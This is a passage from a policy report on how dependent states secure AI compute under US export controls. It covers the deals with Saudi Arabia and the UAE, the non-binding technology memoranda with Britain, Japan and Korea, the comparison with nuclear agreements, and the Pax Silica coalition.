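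Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effect on investment. Earlier in the year, after a request from the FBI, Indonesian police had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks with no GPUs in them.

Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that Brazil's government was also assessing the impact of the US rule. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) notes that the rule could affect the federal government's planned supercomputer purchase and the private data centres encouraged by Brazil's Redata scheme, although it is not a general embargo. Brazil was the only South American country with an accelerator region in the Oxford cloud census, so delays there would affect much of the continent's local supply.

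Malaysia has the most at stake, with 117 approved data-centre projects and nearly $100 billion of investment in the sector since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But he said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips, and he asked Washington to name companies and provide shipping documents. Malaysia is conducting its own investigation of Megaspeed's local unit.

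On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. It would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. Anwar was probably describing a separate demand in the wider trade talks, because the November licences concern chips entering Malaysian data centres rather than chips leaving Malaysian factories. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he said of the American terms that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor industry.

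## What compute access agreements promise and what they cost

Chip buyers in Malaysia and Brazil now depend on BIS officials, who decide each application separately. A government in that position may seek a promise of supply from Washington through an access agreement. In such an agreement, which may or may not be binding, one government allows or eases another's access to compute, and the second accepts conditions in return. No public treaty appears to guarantee compute to any state. The agreements that the United States has signed since 2025 mostly state intentions. The chips move under export licences and company contracts, which don't oblige the American government to keep supplying anyone.

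### Four kinds of deal

News reports use "deal" for documents with very different legal force. A binding treaty creates obligations in international law, so a state that loses its supply of compute has a legal claim, even if no court can make the supplier deliver. A political framework, usually a memorandum or a joint statement, records what governments intend to do, and a government that ignores it may lose some credibility but breaks no law.

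An export licence allows a shipment but doesn't oblige anyone to make it, and the buyer's government isn't a party to it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice under its own regulations. A company contract obliges the seller to deliver and the buyer to pay, and courts can enforce it. But such contracts commonly excuse a seller whose government has forbidden the delivery.

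Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to AI models depends on the export bureaucracies of two states, companies' terms of service and ad hoc bargains between governments. The same seems to be true of access to chips. Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, rests on a political declaration.

### Terms to look for

Elly Rostoum argues in her essay for CEPA that allocating hundreds of thousands of leading chips is closer to granting military basing rights or nuclear cooperation than to ordinary export licensing. When American officials considered large sales to the United Arab Emirates, they discussed where the chips would go, who would run them and what obligations would come with them. A dependent state needs answers to a few more questions:

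- How many chips does the agreement promise, of which generation and by what date?
- Where will they be?
- Who will operate them?
- What security rules apply, and who inspects?
- Which Chinese technology does the buyer have to give up?
- What investment does the supplier want in return?
- How long does the agreement last?
- What counts as a breach, how much notice must a party give before leaving, and what happens to chips already delivered?

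The delivery date matters almost as much as the size of the order. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, an order that arrives a year late gives the buyer only 40 percent of the share of world compute it would have provided on time.

### Saudi Arabia: a framework, a licence and a contract

On 18 November 2025, during a visit by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced several agreements with Saudi Arabia. One was an AI memorandum that gives the kingdom "access to world-leading American systems", according to a passage quoted by AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf. The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. Their *Joint Statement* (2025) lists the supply of advanced semiconductors, infrastructure, applications and investment among the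 subjects covered. The statement does not specify a number of chips, an end date or any consequence for a side that stops cooperating.

A US export licence allows Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. If each counts as one B300 GPU, that is about 2.7 times the basic cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for a whole middle-group country through 2027.

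The licence is still small beside Humain's plans. Also on 19 November, Humain announced a partnership with Nvidia to deploy up to 600,000 chips over three years, SpaceDaily reported. The licence covers about 6 percent of that number. Some of the other chips may go to data centres in the United States, where Humain is also expanding and needs no export licence. For the rest, Humain still needed the American government's permission.

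The Commerce Department made the licence conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish these requirements and to define the time between approval and delivery. Without published conditions, a bank lending to Humain can't tell what would put the supply at risk.

In October 2025, Tareq Amin, chief executive of the Saudi AI company Humain, said it had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy Huawei equipment (Bloomberg Government, *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech*, 2025). He was speaking only for Humain, so the promise doesn't cover other Saudi companies. The kingdom has also pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, and *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes chip access as one part of that package. Because the wider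 relationship also includes defence and energy, nobody can say how much of the investment was pledged in return for chips.

By the end of August 2026, AMD accelerators in Saudi Arabia were serving Humain's customers (TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). In October, Humain announced a further 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, or about 27,000 GPUs, with the first due by the end of the year (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). But 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). If the GPUs are divided in proportion to power, about 11,000 are left for other customers.

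Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reports that Saudi Arabia still lacks the export status that lets the Emirati company G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. Humain is seeking outside investors, partly because the Saudi government wants it to use less state money. Mohammed Soliman, who wrote the Middle East Institute's memo, thinks outside capital would also prepare it for an arrangement like G42's. Humain hopes to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030. At the memo's figure of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, that would take 950,000 chips, 27 times as many as the 2025 licence allows.

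### Britain, Japan and South Korea: memoranda without chips

Britain isn't on the American list of countries that need chip licences, so its agreement had less to settle. The two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On compute, the two sides intend to help researchers get time on publicly funded machines and to promote exports of chips, data centres and models. The memorandum doesn't promise any specific amount of compute, commit any money or create legally binding obligations. In *Trade Agreements*, a written answer to Parliament, the British minister Narayan (2026) calls it a "political and policy-level understanding".

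Either government can leave by giving written notice, and if they can't agree on an end date, the cooperation stops after 180 days. The notice period covers only the cooperation described in the memorandum, and each country's existing law still applies. The United States could therefore require licences for chips going to Britain without giving 180 days' notice, so the memorandum doesn't guarantee Britain the protection that Anthropic's foreign customers lacked in June 2026.

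The memorandum also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal, so either side can delay it over issues unrelated to AI. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes how the memorandum stalled almost at once over British food rules, online safety law and the Digital Services Tax, a 2 percent tax on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Talks restarted in February 2026, but by late October the two governments had only partly revived the deal.

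In August, after President Trump threatened 100 percent tariffs, Britain signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Washington has opposed the tax since 2020, so the dispute isn't about compute, but the memorandum gives American negotiators one more thing to withhold in it.

Companies had pledged most of the compute that Britain expected. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mainly in AI infrastructure, and Kirkwood reports that companies have since abandoned some of it. In October 2026 Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for a supercomputer that the British company Nscale planned to build at Loughton in Essex. Delays in connecting the site to the grid had put the project in doubt, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft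 Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). Britain can therefore lose promised compute even if no government changes its policy.

Japan and South Korea signed similar deals with the United States in October 2025. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) emphasises space, 6G networks and fusion in its account of the Japanese deal. Dallas Express reports that this deal is also not legally binding and that either side can end it with 180 days' notice. Under the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), the two sides act through that office and the White House's science office, which doesn't license chip exports. The American Institute of Physics notes that the United States already had formal science agreements with both countries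 and designed the new memoranda not to conflict with them.

South Korea's experience shows that such a memorandum settles little. Bauerle Danzman wrote in June 2026 that the country faced demands to invest in American data centres in return for chips, with officials citing the Gulf deals as their template. The November rule did not add South Korea to the list of countries that need licences, which removes much of the pressure for now, but the Commerce Secretary can still add it.

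### A supercomputer in India and a campus in Kenya

India has a UAE-financed supercomputer, established in 2026, that runs on American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski present it as a workable middle path for states that can't afford such a machine alone. They don't report who operates it, how long the arrangement lasts or what India gave in return.

Those terms matter more to India than who paid. The machine is on Indian territory, so it could keep running if the UAE refused to finance an expansion. But if an Emirati company operates it, that company could suspend the service. The UAE also can't guarantee India future chips without the US government's permission, because G42's licence-free purchases have an end date and American export law covers resales too.

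Kenya's main asset in negotiations is geothermal electricity. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion package for the country, including a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria that G42 and its partners would build to run Microsoft's cloud. The companies signed a letter of intent with Kenya's information ministry and expected the cloud region to open within 24 months, counted from when they sign final agreements. In their survey of national programmes in mid-2026, Woodward and Rogoyski list a geothermal campus with foreign partners as Kenya's flagship project and say the country still depends on foreign platforms and hardware.

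A host like Kenya could ask for a reserved share of the compute at a fixed price. At the roughly 3.1 kilowatts per GPU in Humain's latest plan, 5 percent of a 100-megawatt site would be about 1,600 GPUs, enough to run 25 copies of an open-weight model the size of Kimi K3. Kenya would have the most bargaining power before it committed its electricity and land. It would also need the right to keep the site running if the foreign operator left, because its share would be useless if the site closed.

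The table sets out the known terms of the four cases.

| Term | Saudi Arabia | Britain | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Political framework, export licence, company contracts | Non-binding memorandum, company pledges | Emirati financing for a machine with American chips | Letter of intent with two companies |
| Quantity | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents, in the licence | None in the memorandum | Not reported | No number of chips |
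| Location | Saudi Arabia | Britain, for most of the pledges | India | Olkaria |
| Operator | Humain | Private companies | Not reported | Microsoft, for the cloud service |
| Security rules | Required but unpublished | General aims for research security | Not reported | Not reported |
| Limits on Chinese technology | Humain's promise not to buy from Huawei | None in the memorandum | Not reported | Not reported |
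| Return for the supplier | Part of a $600 billion investment pledge | Progress on a wider trade deal | Not reported | Geothermal power and a site |
| Duration and exit | No end date in the joint statement; BIS can revoke the licence without notice | No end date; 180 days' notice | Not reported | Opening due 24 months after final agreements |
| Latest known state | AMD chips running, more Nvidia chips due | Talks partly revived, some pledges abandoned | Established in 2026 | Flagship project in mid-2026 |

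None of the four has a public promise of chips for a fixed number of years. By contrast, the 1975 US-Soviet grain agreement set minimum yearly purchases.

### What nuclear agreements could lend to a compute treaty

American civil nuclear agreements are the closest existing model for a binding treaty on compute. The United States and Saudi Arabia announced that they had finished negotiating one at the same November 2025 summit as their AI partnership, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia and US seal major AI and civil nuclear agreements*. They signed a nuclear agreement on 22 July 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Rubio* (2026) quotes the Secretary of State as saying that any such agreement would include safeguards and go to Congress. No law requires an agreement on chips to do either of these things.

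Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets the conditions for nuclear agreements. Before American companies can export reactors or fuel, the partner country must promise not to use them for weapons and must accept international inspections. It also needs American consent to transfer, enrich or reprocess the material. If it tests a nuclear explosive or breaks its inspection agreement, the United States can demand the material back. An agreement that meets all the conditions takes effect unless Congress votes against it within 90 days of continuous session.

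Compute access agreements legally bind both sides but place most of the duties on the buyer. They generally provide a framework for supply without guaranteeing it, and exporters still need licences for individual shipments.

In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply enriched uranium for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and four years later Congress barred nuclear fuel exports to countries that, like India, kept some of their nuclear sites closed to inspectors. The new law overrode the promise, but the cut-off took years and India still had a claim. The two governments settled that claim in 1982 by agreeing that France would supply Tarapur instead.

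The US-India nuclear agreement of 2008 contains more detailed assurances. The United States agreed to support an Indian fuel reserve and, if supplies failed, to bring together friendly supplier countries to restore them. Either party must give a year's notice to end the agreement and must pay for any material it takes back. But President George W. Bush told Congress that the fuel assurances were political commitments, which the agreement did not make legally binding.

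A compute treaty could borrow several of these terms. If the law set out the conditions, a buyer would know them before negotiating. The treaty could define a breach, such as reselling chips to a Chinese company, and require notice before either party left. It could also let the buyer build up a reserve of chips and spare parts while supply continued.

Other parts of nuclear fuel agreements wouldn't carry over well to compute. Reactor fuel of the right type stays useful for decades, whereas a promise of today's chips would be worth little by 2035. A treaty would have to promise a share of each new generation, which would commit the supplier to selling chips that nobody has designed yet. Inspectors can count chips as they count fuel rods, but they can't tell from a count what the chips are computing. Letting a foreign government see the computations could expose the host's secrets. Taking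 chips back would not recover models that the buyer had already trained and copied. France was able to replace the United States as the fuel supplier at Tarapur, but no other country can yet supply advanced accelerators in comparable numbers.

### Proposals for guaranteed access

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states, alone or in groups, to negotiate standing assurances like those that governments use for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access fails. They also want American packages of chips, cloud services and models to carry enforceable guarantees of continuity, with fallback purchase rights. Under their proposal, if the United States restricted a model, allied cyber-security agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and teams responding to attacks would keep their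 access. Dependent states could bargain with what they control, such as Dutch lithography machines.

A notice period is most useful for hosted models. Suppose a health ministry needs 60 days to move a service to an open-weight model on its own chips. With 60 days' notice it can switch without interrupting the service, but with a week's notice it goes 53 days without it. For chip purchases, a notice period is much less useful unless the supplier has to keep delivering until it ends.

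Washington is unlikely to sign anything that would stop it from acting quickly on a threat to its own security. In June 2026 it believed that Fable 5 could help attackers, and a 60-day notice period would have kept the model on sale in the meantime. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the hacking abilities that lead a government to restrict a model are the same ones that allied defenders need. Bauerle Danzman thinks the Trump administration also avoids formal commitments because they would limit what it can trade in the next negotiation. She points to its threat in March 2026 to cut off all trade with Spain, after Spain refused to let American forces use joint bases for strikes on Iran.

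These are good reasons not to expect an unconditional guarantee, but governments could agree on a procedure. The United States could keep the right to restrict a model immediately if it gave the partner written reasons within a week and exempted a list of hospitals and public agencies. The restriction would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it. The June withdrawal, which lasted 19 days for Fable 5, would have met the time limit but not the other two conditions, because the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern and exempted no foreign hospital.

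The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. European governments then paid for their own system, Galileo, despite their alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this that assurances of access are never fully credible, so even a compute access agreement with good procedures would leave the buyer a reason to keep a fallback.

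A buyer can improve its position by tying its investment to deliveries. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion six months before Humain received a licence for 35,000 chips. A state that invested in stages, each after a delivery of chips and spare parts, would have less to lose if Washington stopped the supply, and Washington would forgo the remaining investment.

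## The United Arab Emirates: an access agreement during a war

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years but waited almost a year for its first announced delivery of chips. Since July 2026, its government and a short list of companies have been able to import AI chips without a licence. The United States granted this exemption during a war in which the UAE helped it against Iran and Iranian attacks damaged data centres in the UAE.

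### Leaving Chinese suppliers

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42, the Emirati AI company that owns Stargate UAE. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so the company's promises are hard to separate from the state's. Until about 2024, Chinese technology filled G42's data centres, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

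In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. According to CEPA, the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE on strict conditions, including that G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" with binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. Despite its name, the agreement seems to be part of the partnership between Microsoft and G42, which consulted both governments on it.

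G42 gave up less than it might seem, at least in accelerators, because China had few to sell. Just Security noted in 2025 that the first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 of them.

### The framework of May 2025

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* promises American help with a 1-gigawatt data centre, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. It also promises a working group within 30 days, but does not specify a number of chips.

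The commonly quoted figures come from the press. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, citing a Bloomberg report, puts the quota at up to 500,000 Nvidia processors a year. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, adds that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the United States.

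| Term | Official statements | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1 gigawatt, out of a planned 5 | $30 billion for the first gigawatt |
| Chips | No number | Up to 500,000 a year |
| G42's share | Not mentioned | 20 percent |
| Investment | $1.4 trillion, by the Emirati government's account; matching investment in American AI infrastructure | A dollar in the United States for each dollar in the UAE |
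| Security | "Robust" American standards | At first, chips only for data centres that approved American companies run |
| China | Not mentioned in the May announcement | The UAE cuts its AI ties |

Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee point out that the Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped that same week, would have capped the UAE's imports. The basic cap allowed about 13,000 B300s in total through 2027. If the reported quota is right, the UAE could now import roughly 38 times as many in a single year. This comparison somewhat overstates the increase, because the Diffusion Rule also let approved American cloud companies build beyond a country's cap, and four-fifths of the new quota was for American companies.

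David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed the fear that the chips would end up in China. In a post quoted by The National (2025), he wrote that AI hardware is bulky and "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", so a security agreement and inspections would be enough. That is a fair point about smuggling, but a Chinese company could rent the chips over the internet without moving them, and an inspector counting servers in Abu Dhabi would not detect this.

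### A year of waiting for chips

The first licences, issued later in 2025, covered tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. All went to American companies with data centres in the UAE, and none to G42. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains why G42's own chips took longer. The Commerce Department reportedly held back approval until it had pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, the State Department hinted at worries about sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about Emirati ties to China.

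On 19 November 2025 the department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips, the same number it allowed Saudi Arabia's Humain. G42 was to run them inside a compliance system that G42 had developed and the department had approved, according to The Free Press Journal's *America Opens The Gate For Advanced Chips To G42*. The first shipment arrived on 8 May 2026, The National (2026) reported. Emirati officials called it a first batch but did not say how many chips it contained. By early July G42 had received nothing more.

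Even the full 35,000 chips would have filled only 7 percent of one gigawatt of capacity, based on the Middle East Institute's figure of about 500,000 chips per gigawatt. By the same figure, the whole campus would hold about 2.5 million chips, equal to five years of the reported national quota or 25 years of G42's one-fifth share.

These figures depend on how much power each chip needs. Humain's latest plan allows about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, compared with the 2 kilowatts implied by the institute's figure. At Humain's rate, 35,000 chips would use 11 percent of a gigawatt, and the campus would hold about 1.6 million chips, just over three years' quota.

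### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July BIS moved the UAE into the country group that gets the most favourable treatment under American export law, alongside long-standing allies. For AI chips, however, the UAE didn't get quite the same terms as the others in the group. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for the country and exempts only these buyers:

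- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries, with no end date

Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Il Foglio notes that the exemption has no public limit on quantity, so the reported quota may no longer matter.

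G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline or apply again. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports a plan for American investors to own most of G42. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already hold stakes. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported in September that American ownership of the company was under discussion.

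### Whether the chips were a reward for the war

The American government itself connected the rule to the war. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, "including Operation Epic Fury", the US campaign against Iran. According to Libnanews's (2026) summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, that support included flying dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepting hundreds of missiles and keeping oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. The Journal also reported that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began.

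The chips' influence on the UAE's decision to help is harder to judge. Iran was firing at the Emirates, which would have wanted to shoot down the missiles whatever Washington offered. The UAE also had a claim to the chips before the war, since it became a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and the framework dates from May 2025. Most likely, its help in the war led Washington to act on a promise that had been stalled in the American bureaucracy for over a year.

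Before the November 2025 approval, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. A Just Security article suggests that these ties may also have helped secure the approval, but the public evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

Very few dependent states could follow this route, because hardly any have an air force that Washington needs in an ongoing war. Those that might, including Saudi Arabia and Israel, will probably ask for the same terms, and the Just Security article expresses doubt that the United States can keep favouring the UAE over both.

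### Attacks on Gulf data centres

In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also targeted. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

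Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the first attacks. By comparison, the American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 kept that model offline for 19 days. Iran has caused the longer interruption, although it has no authority over any chip company and no place in the supply chain.

An attack also reverses the usual advice about sovereignty, because chips that a state owns and keeps at home are the form of access most exposed to missiles. They are still the best protection against a supplier's order to cut off access. A ministry that rents compute in Frankfurt or uses a hosted model in Ohio keeps its service during an attack as long as its internet connection works. A state can copy its data and stored models abroad in advance, as Estonia does with its databases, but it also needs spare chips there to run the models, and chips are scarce.

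Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Four said the single site of 26 square kilometres would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first gigawatt of capacity would stay where it is but be modified to protect it from air attack. Officials were considering underground halls, drone and missile interceptors, and space inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Reuters couldn't establish how close they were to a decision or what the changes would cost. G42 replied that work was going as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

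If the chips are spread across ten equal sites, an attack that disables one site takes out a tenth of the country's compute instead of all of it. But each site then needs its own air defences, backup power and backup cooling, and distance makes it harder to use all the chips to train one model. The sites can also fail together if they depend on the same power stations or get spare parts through the same port.

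The war has also weakened the commercial case. The Just Security article draws on a model by two of its authors, in which connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States. The article then assumes a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of capital spending a year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE earns less than one in the United States. For the $30 billion first phase, the insurance alone would cost $150 million a year. The article calls these assumptions relatively conservative, and they exclude the possibility that investors stay away.

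Construction has continued all the same. In December Khazna, G42's data-centre company, finished the two buildings that will hold the campus's first 200 megawatts and began commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Reuters had also reported a target of 200 megawatts for 2026, while the Emirati embassy promised 500 megawatts on its website. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman, so some of the country's capacity will be outside the campus.

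### What Washington received

Supporters of the agreement say it tied a rich and well-connected state to American technology. When the first chips arrived, the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said, "We are not hedging". In a memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman argues that American rules will keep the Gulf on American hardware as it builds at gigawatt scale, and that American companies can serve Asia and Africa from there. G42 is testing a monitoring system that would let American officials check in real time who is using the chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the system and described it as voluntary.

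The Just Security article argues that with the July rule, the United States gave away control over compute, perhaps one of its most valuable assets, for very little. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. American officials also dropped the conditions they had attached to earlier licences, including limits on remote use by Chinese customers.

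The order of events supports them. G42 agreed to drop its Chinese suppliers in 2024, in return for far less than it has now, so that break can't count as a concession for the July rule. The matching investment was part of the 2025 framework, and the UAE only reaffirmed it in July. A takeover of G42 by American investors would be a substantial new concession, but it hasn't happened yet.

Their argument about Chinese customers is weaker than it was in July. The November 2026 rule on data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies applies worldwide, and the July rule's exemptions don't override controls on particular uses and users. An Emirati data centre that rented a few hundred of the newest chips to a Chinese company would therefore probably need a licence, although American officials may now find it harder to learn about the rental.

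The claim that the UAE is "not hedging" is also an exaggeration. MGX recently increased its investment in a data centre near Paris for the French AI company Mistral, a sign, according to Just Security, of interest in alternatives to American and Chinese AI. Those alternatives don't yet include chips.

### What each side could withdraw

The United States can apply pressure fastest through its own companies. It could order Microsoft or Oracle to stop serving a customer in Abu Dhabi. If American companies hold four-fifths of the chips, as reportedly planned, such orders could cover most of the compute in the UAE.

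G42's own chips would keep running, but its right to import more is fragile. BIS can let the exemption expire in April without giving a reason. It could also revoke the whole rule as quickly as it issued it, since the rule took effect on the day it was announced and the law required no public comment. The Just Security article argues that the decision is vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington. Congress may act sooner. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that senior members of both parties called in November for chip controls in the annual defence bill. Soliman, however, told Hancock that the Gulf deals were solid because they rest on agreements between governments.

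The UAE can hold back investment it has promised but not yet made, which is probably most of the $1.4 trillion. Its existing investments in American data centres are much less useful as a threat, because they are hard to sell quickly. The UAE could also end G42's voluntary monitoring, or refuse electricity and land to American companies that want to expand. Ending military cooperation would hurt Washington more than any of these, but the UAE would lose an ally while Iranian missiles can still reach it.

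American ownership would make G42's chip supply more secure but reduce its independence. Washington could then give G42 the same orders it can give Microsoft, including orders to hand over data stored in Abu Dhabi. The compute would still be on UAE territory, at a site that Iran has threatened to attack, but the UAE would fail the other two tests of compute sovereignty, which are ownership and chip supply.

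If G42 stays Emirati, it has until April to import as many chips as it can without a licence. The two finished buildings can hold at most about 100,000 chips, or 4 percent of the planned campus. To fill the rest, G42 would need a new approval from BIS, or American partners willing to bring their own chips to a war zone.

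## Coalitions, shared facilities and Chinese supply

Few states have $1.4 trillion to invest in the United States or an air force that Washington needs, so most can't bargain for chips as the UAE did. They can still join an American-led coalition, share machines with other dependent states, or turn to China. Joining the coalition requires little, but its texts contain no promise of chips for members. Sharing machines does give states compute, though nearly all of it runs on imported accelerators. China has sold a fair amount of cloud computing abroad but very few AI chips.

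### The Pax Silica Declaration

Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", covers the AI supply chain from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Jacob Helberg of the US State Department launched it at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States signed the founding text that day, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

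The signatories agree to encourage joint projects, cooperate on screening foreign investment and coordinate how they enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. They also seek to build data centres and networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern", though the text does not name China.

Only one sentence of the Pax Silica declaration deals with supply. In the version printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The signatories don't define a trusted partner, set a quantity or date, or provide any remedy for a member whose supply stops. Members' duties are just as loose. The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is a political statement with no legal force, according to Tao (2026), *EU joining Pax Silica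 comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Euronews.

A Lithuanian government website has a milder version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*. It leaves out a tribute to President Trump and the phrase about countries of concern, and it refers to "excessive" rather than "coercive" dependencies. The promise about access is the same in both versions.

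### How many have signed

Published counts of Pax Silica's members differ, even for the first day. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* gives eleven signatories at the launch, while the Australian government lists seven. Some governments, including the Dutch, attended the summit without signing. For the second summit, in June 2026, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties, but the State Department's announcement named ten, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

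Qatar, the UAE, India, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway signed up to Pax Silica between January and May, bringing the original seven signatories to 14. The ten June signatories reported by the State Department raised the total to 24. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* lists these ten as the EU, its members Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) and Kazakhstan. Italy joined on 31 July, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, making 25 signatories (24 states and the EU). This matches the August count in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*.

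The remaining confusion is mostly about Taiwan, which attended the first summit as a guest and is not among the 25 signatories, although some writers include it. The coalition is meant to secure the chip supply chain, but the government of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, has not signed.

| Text | Date | Signatories | What it offers on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025, with later signatories | 25 by August 2026 | An "endeavor" to provide access to trusted partners |
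| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | An intention to work together to expand access |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 at the signing | Joint protection of technology and infrastructure |

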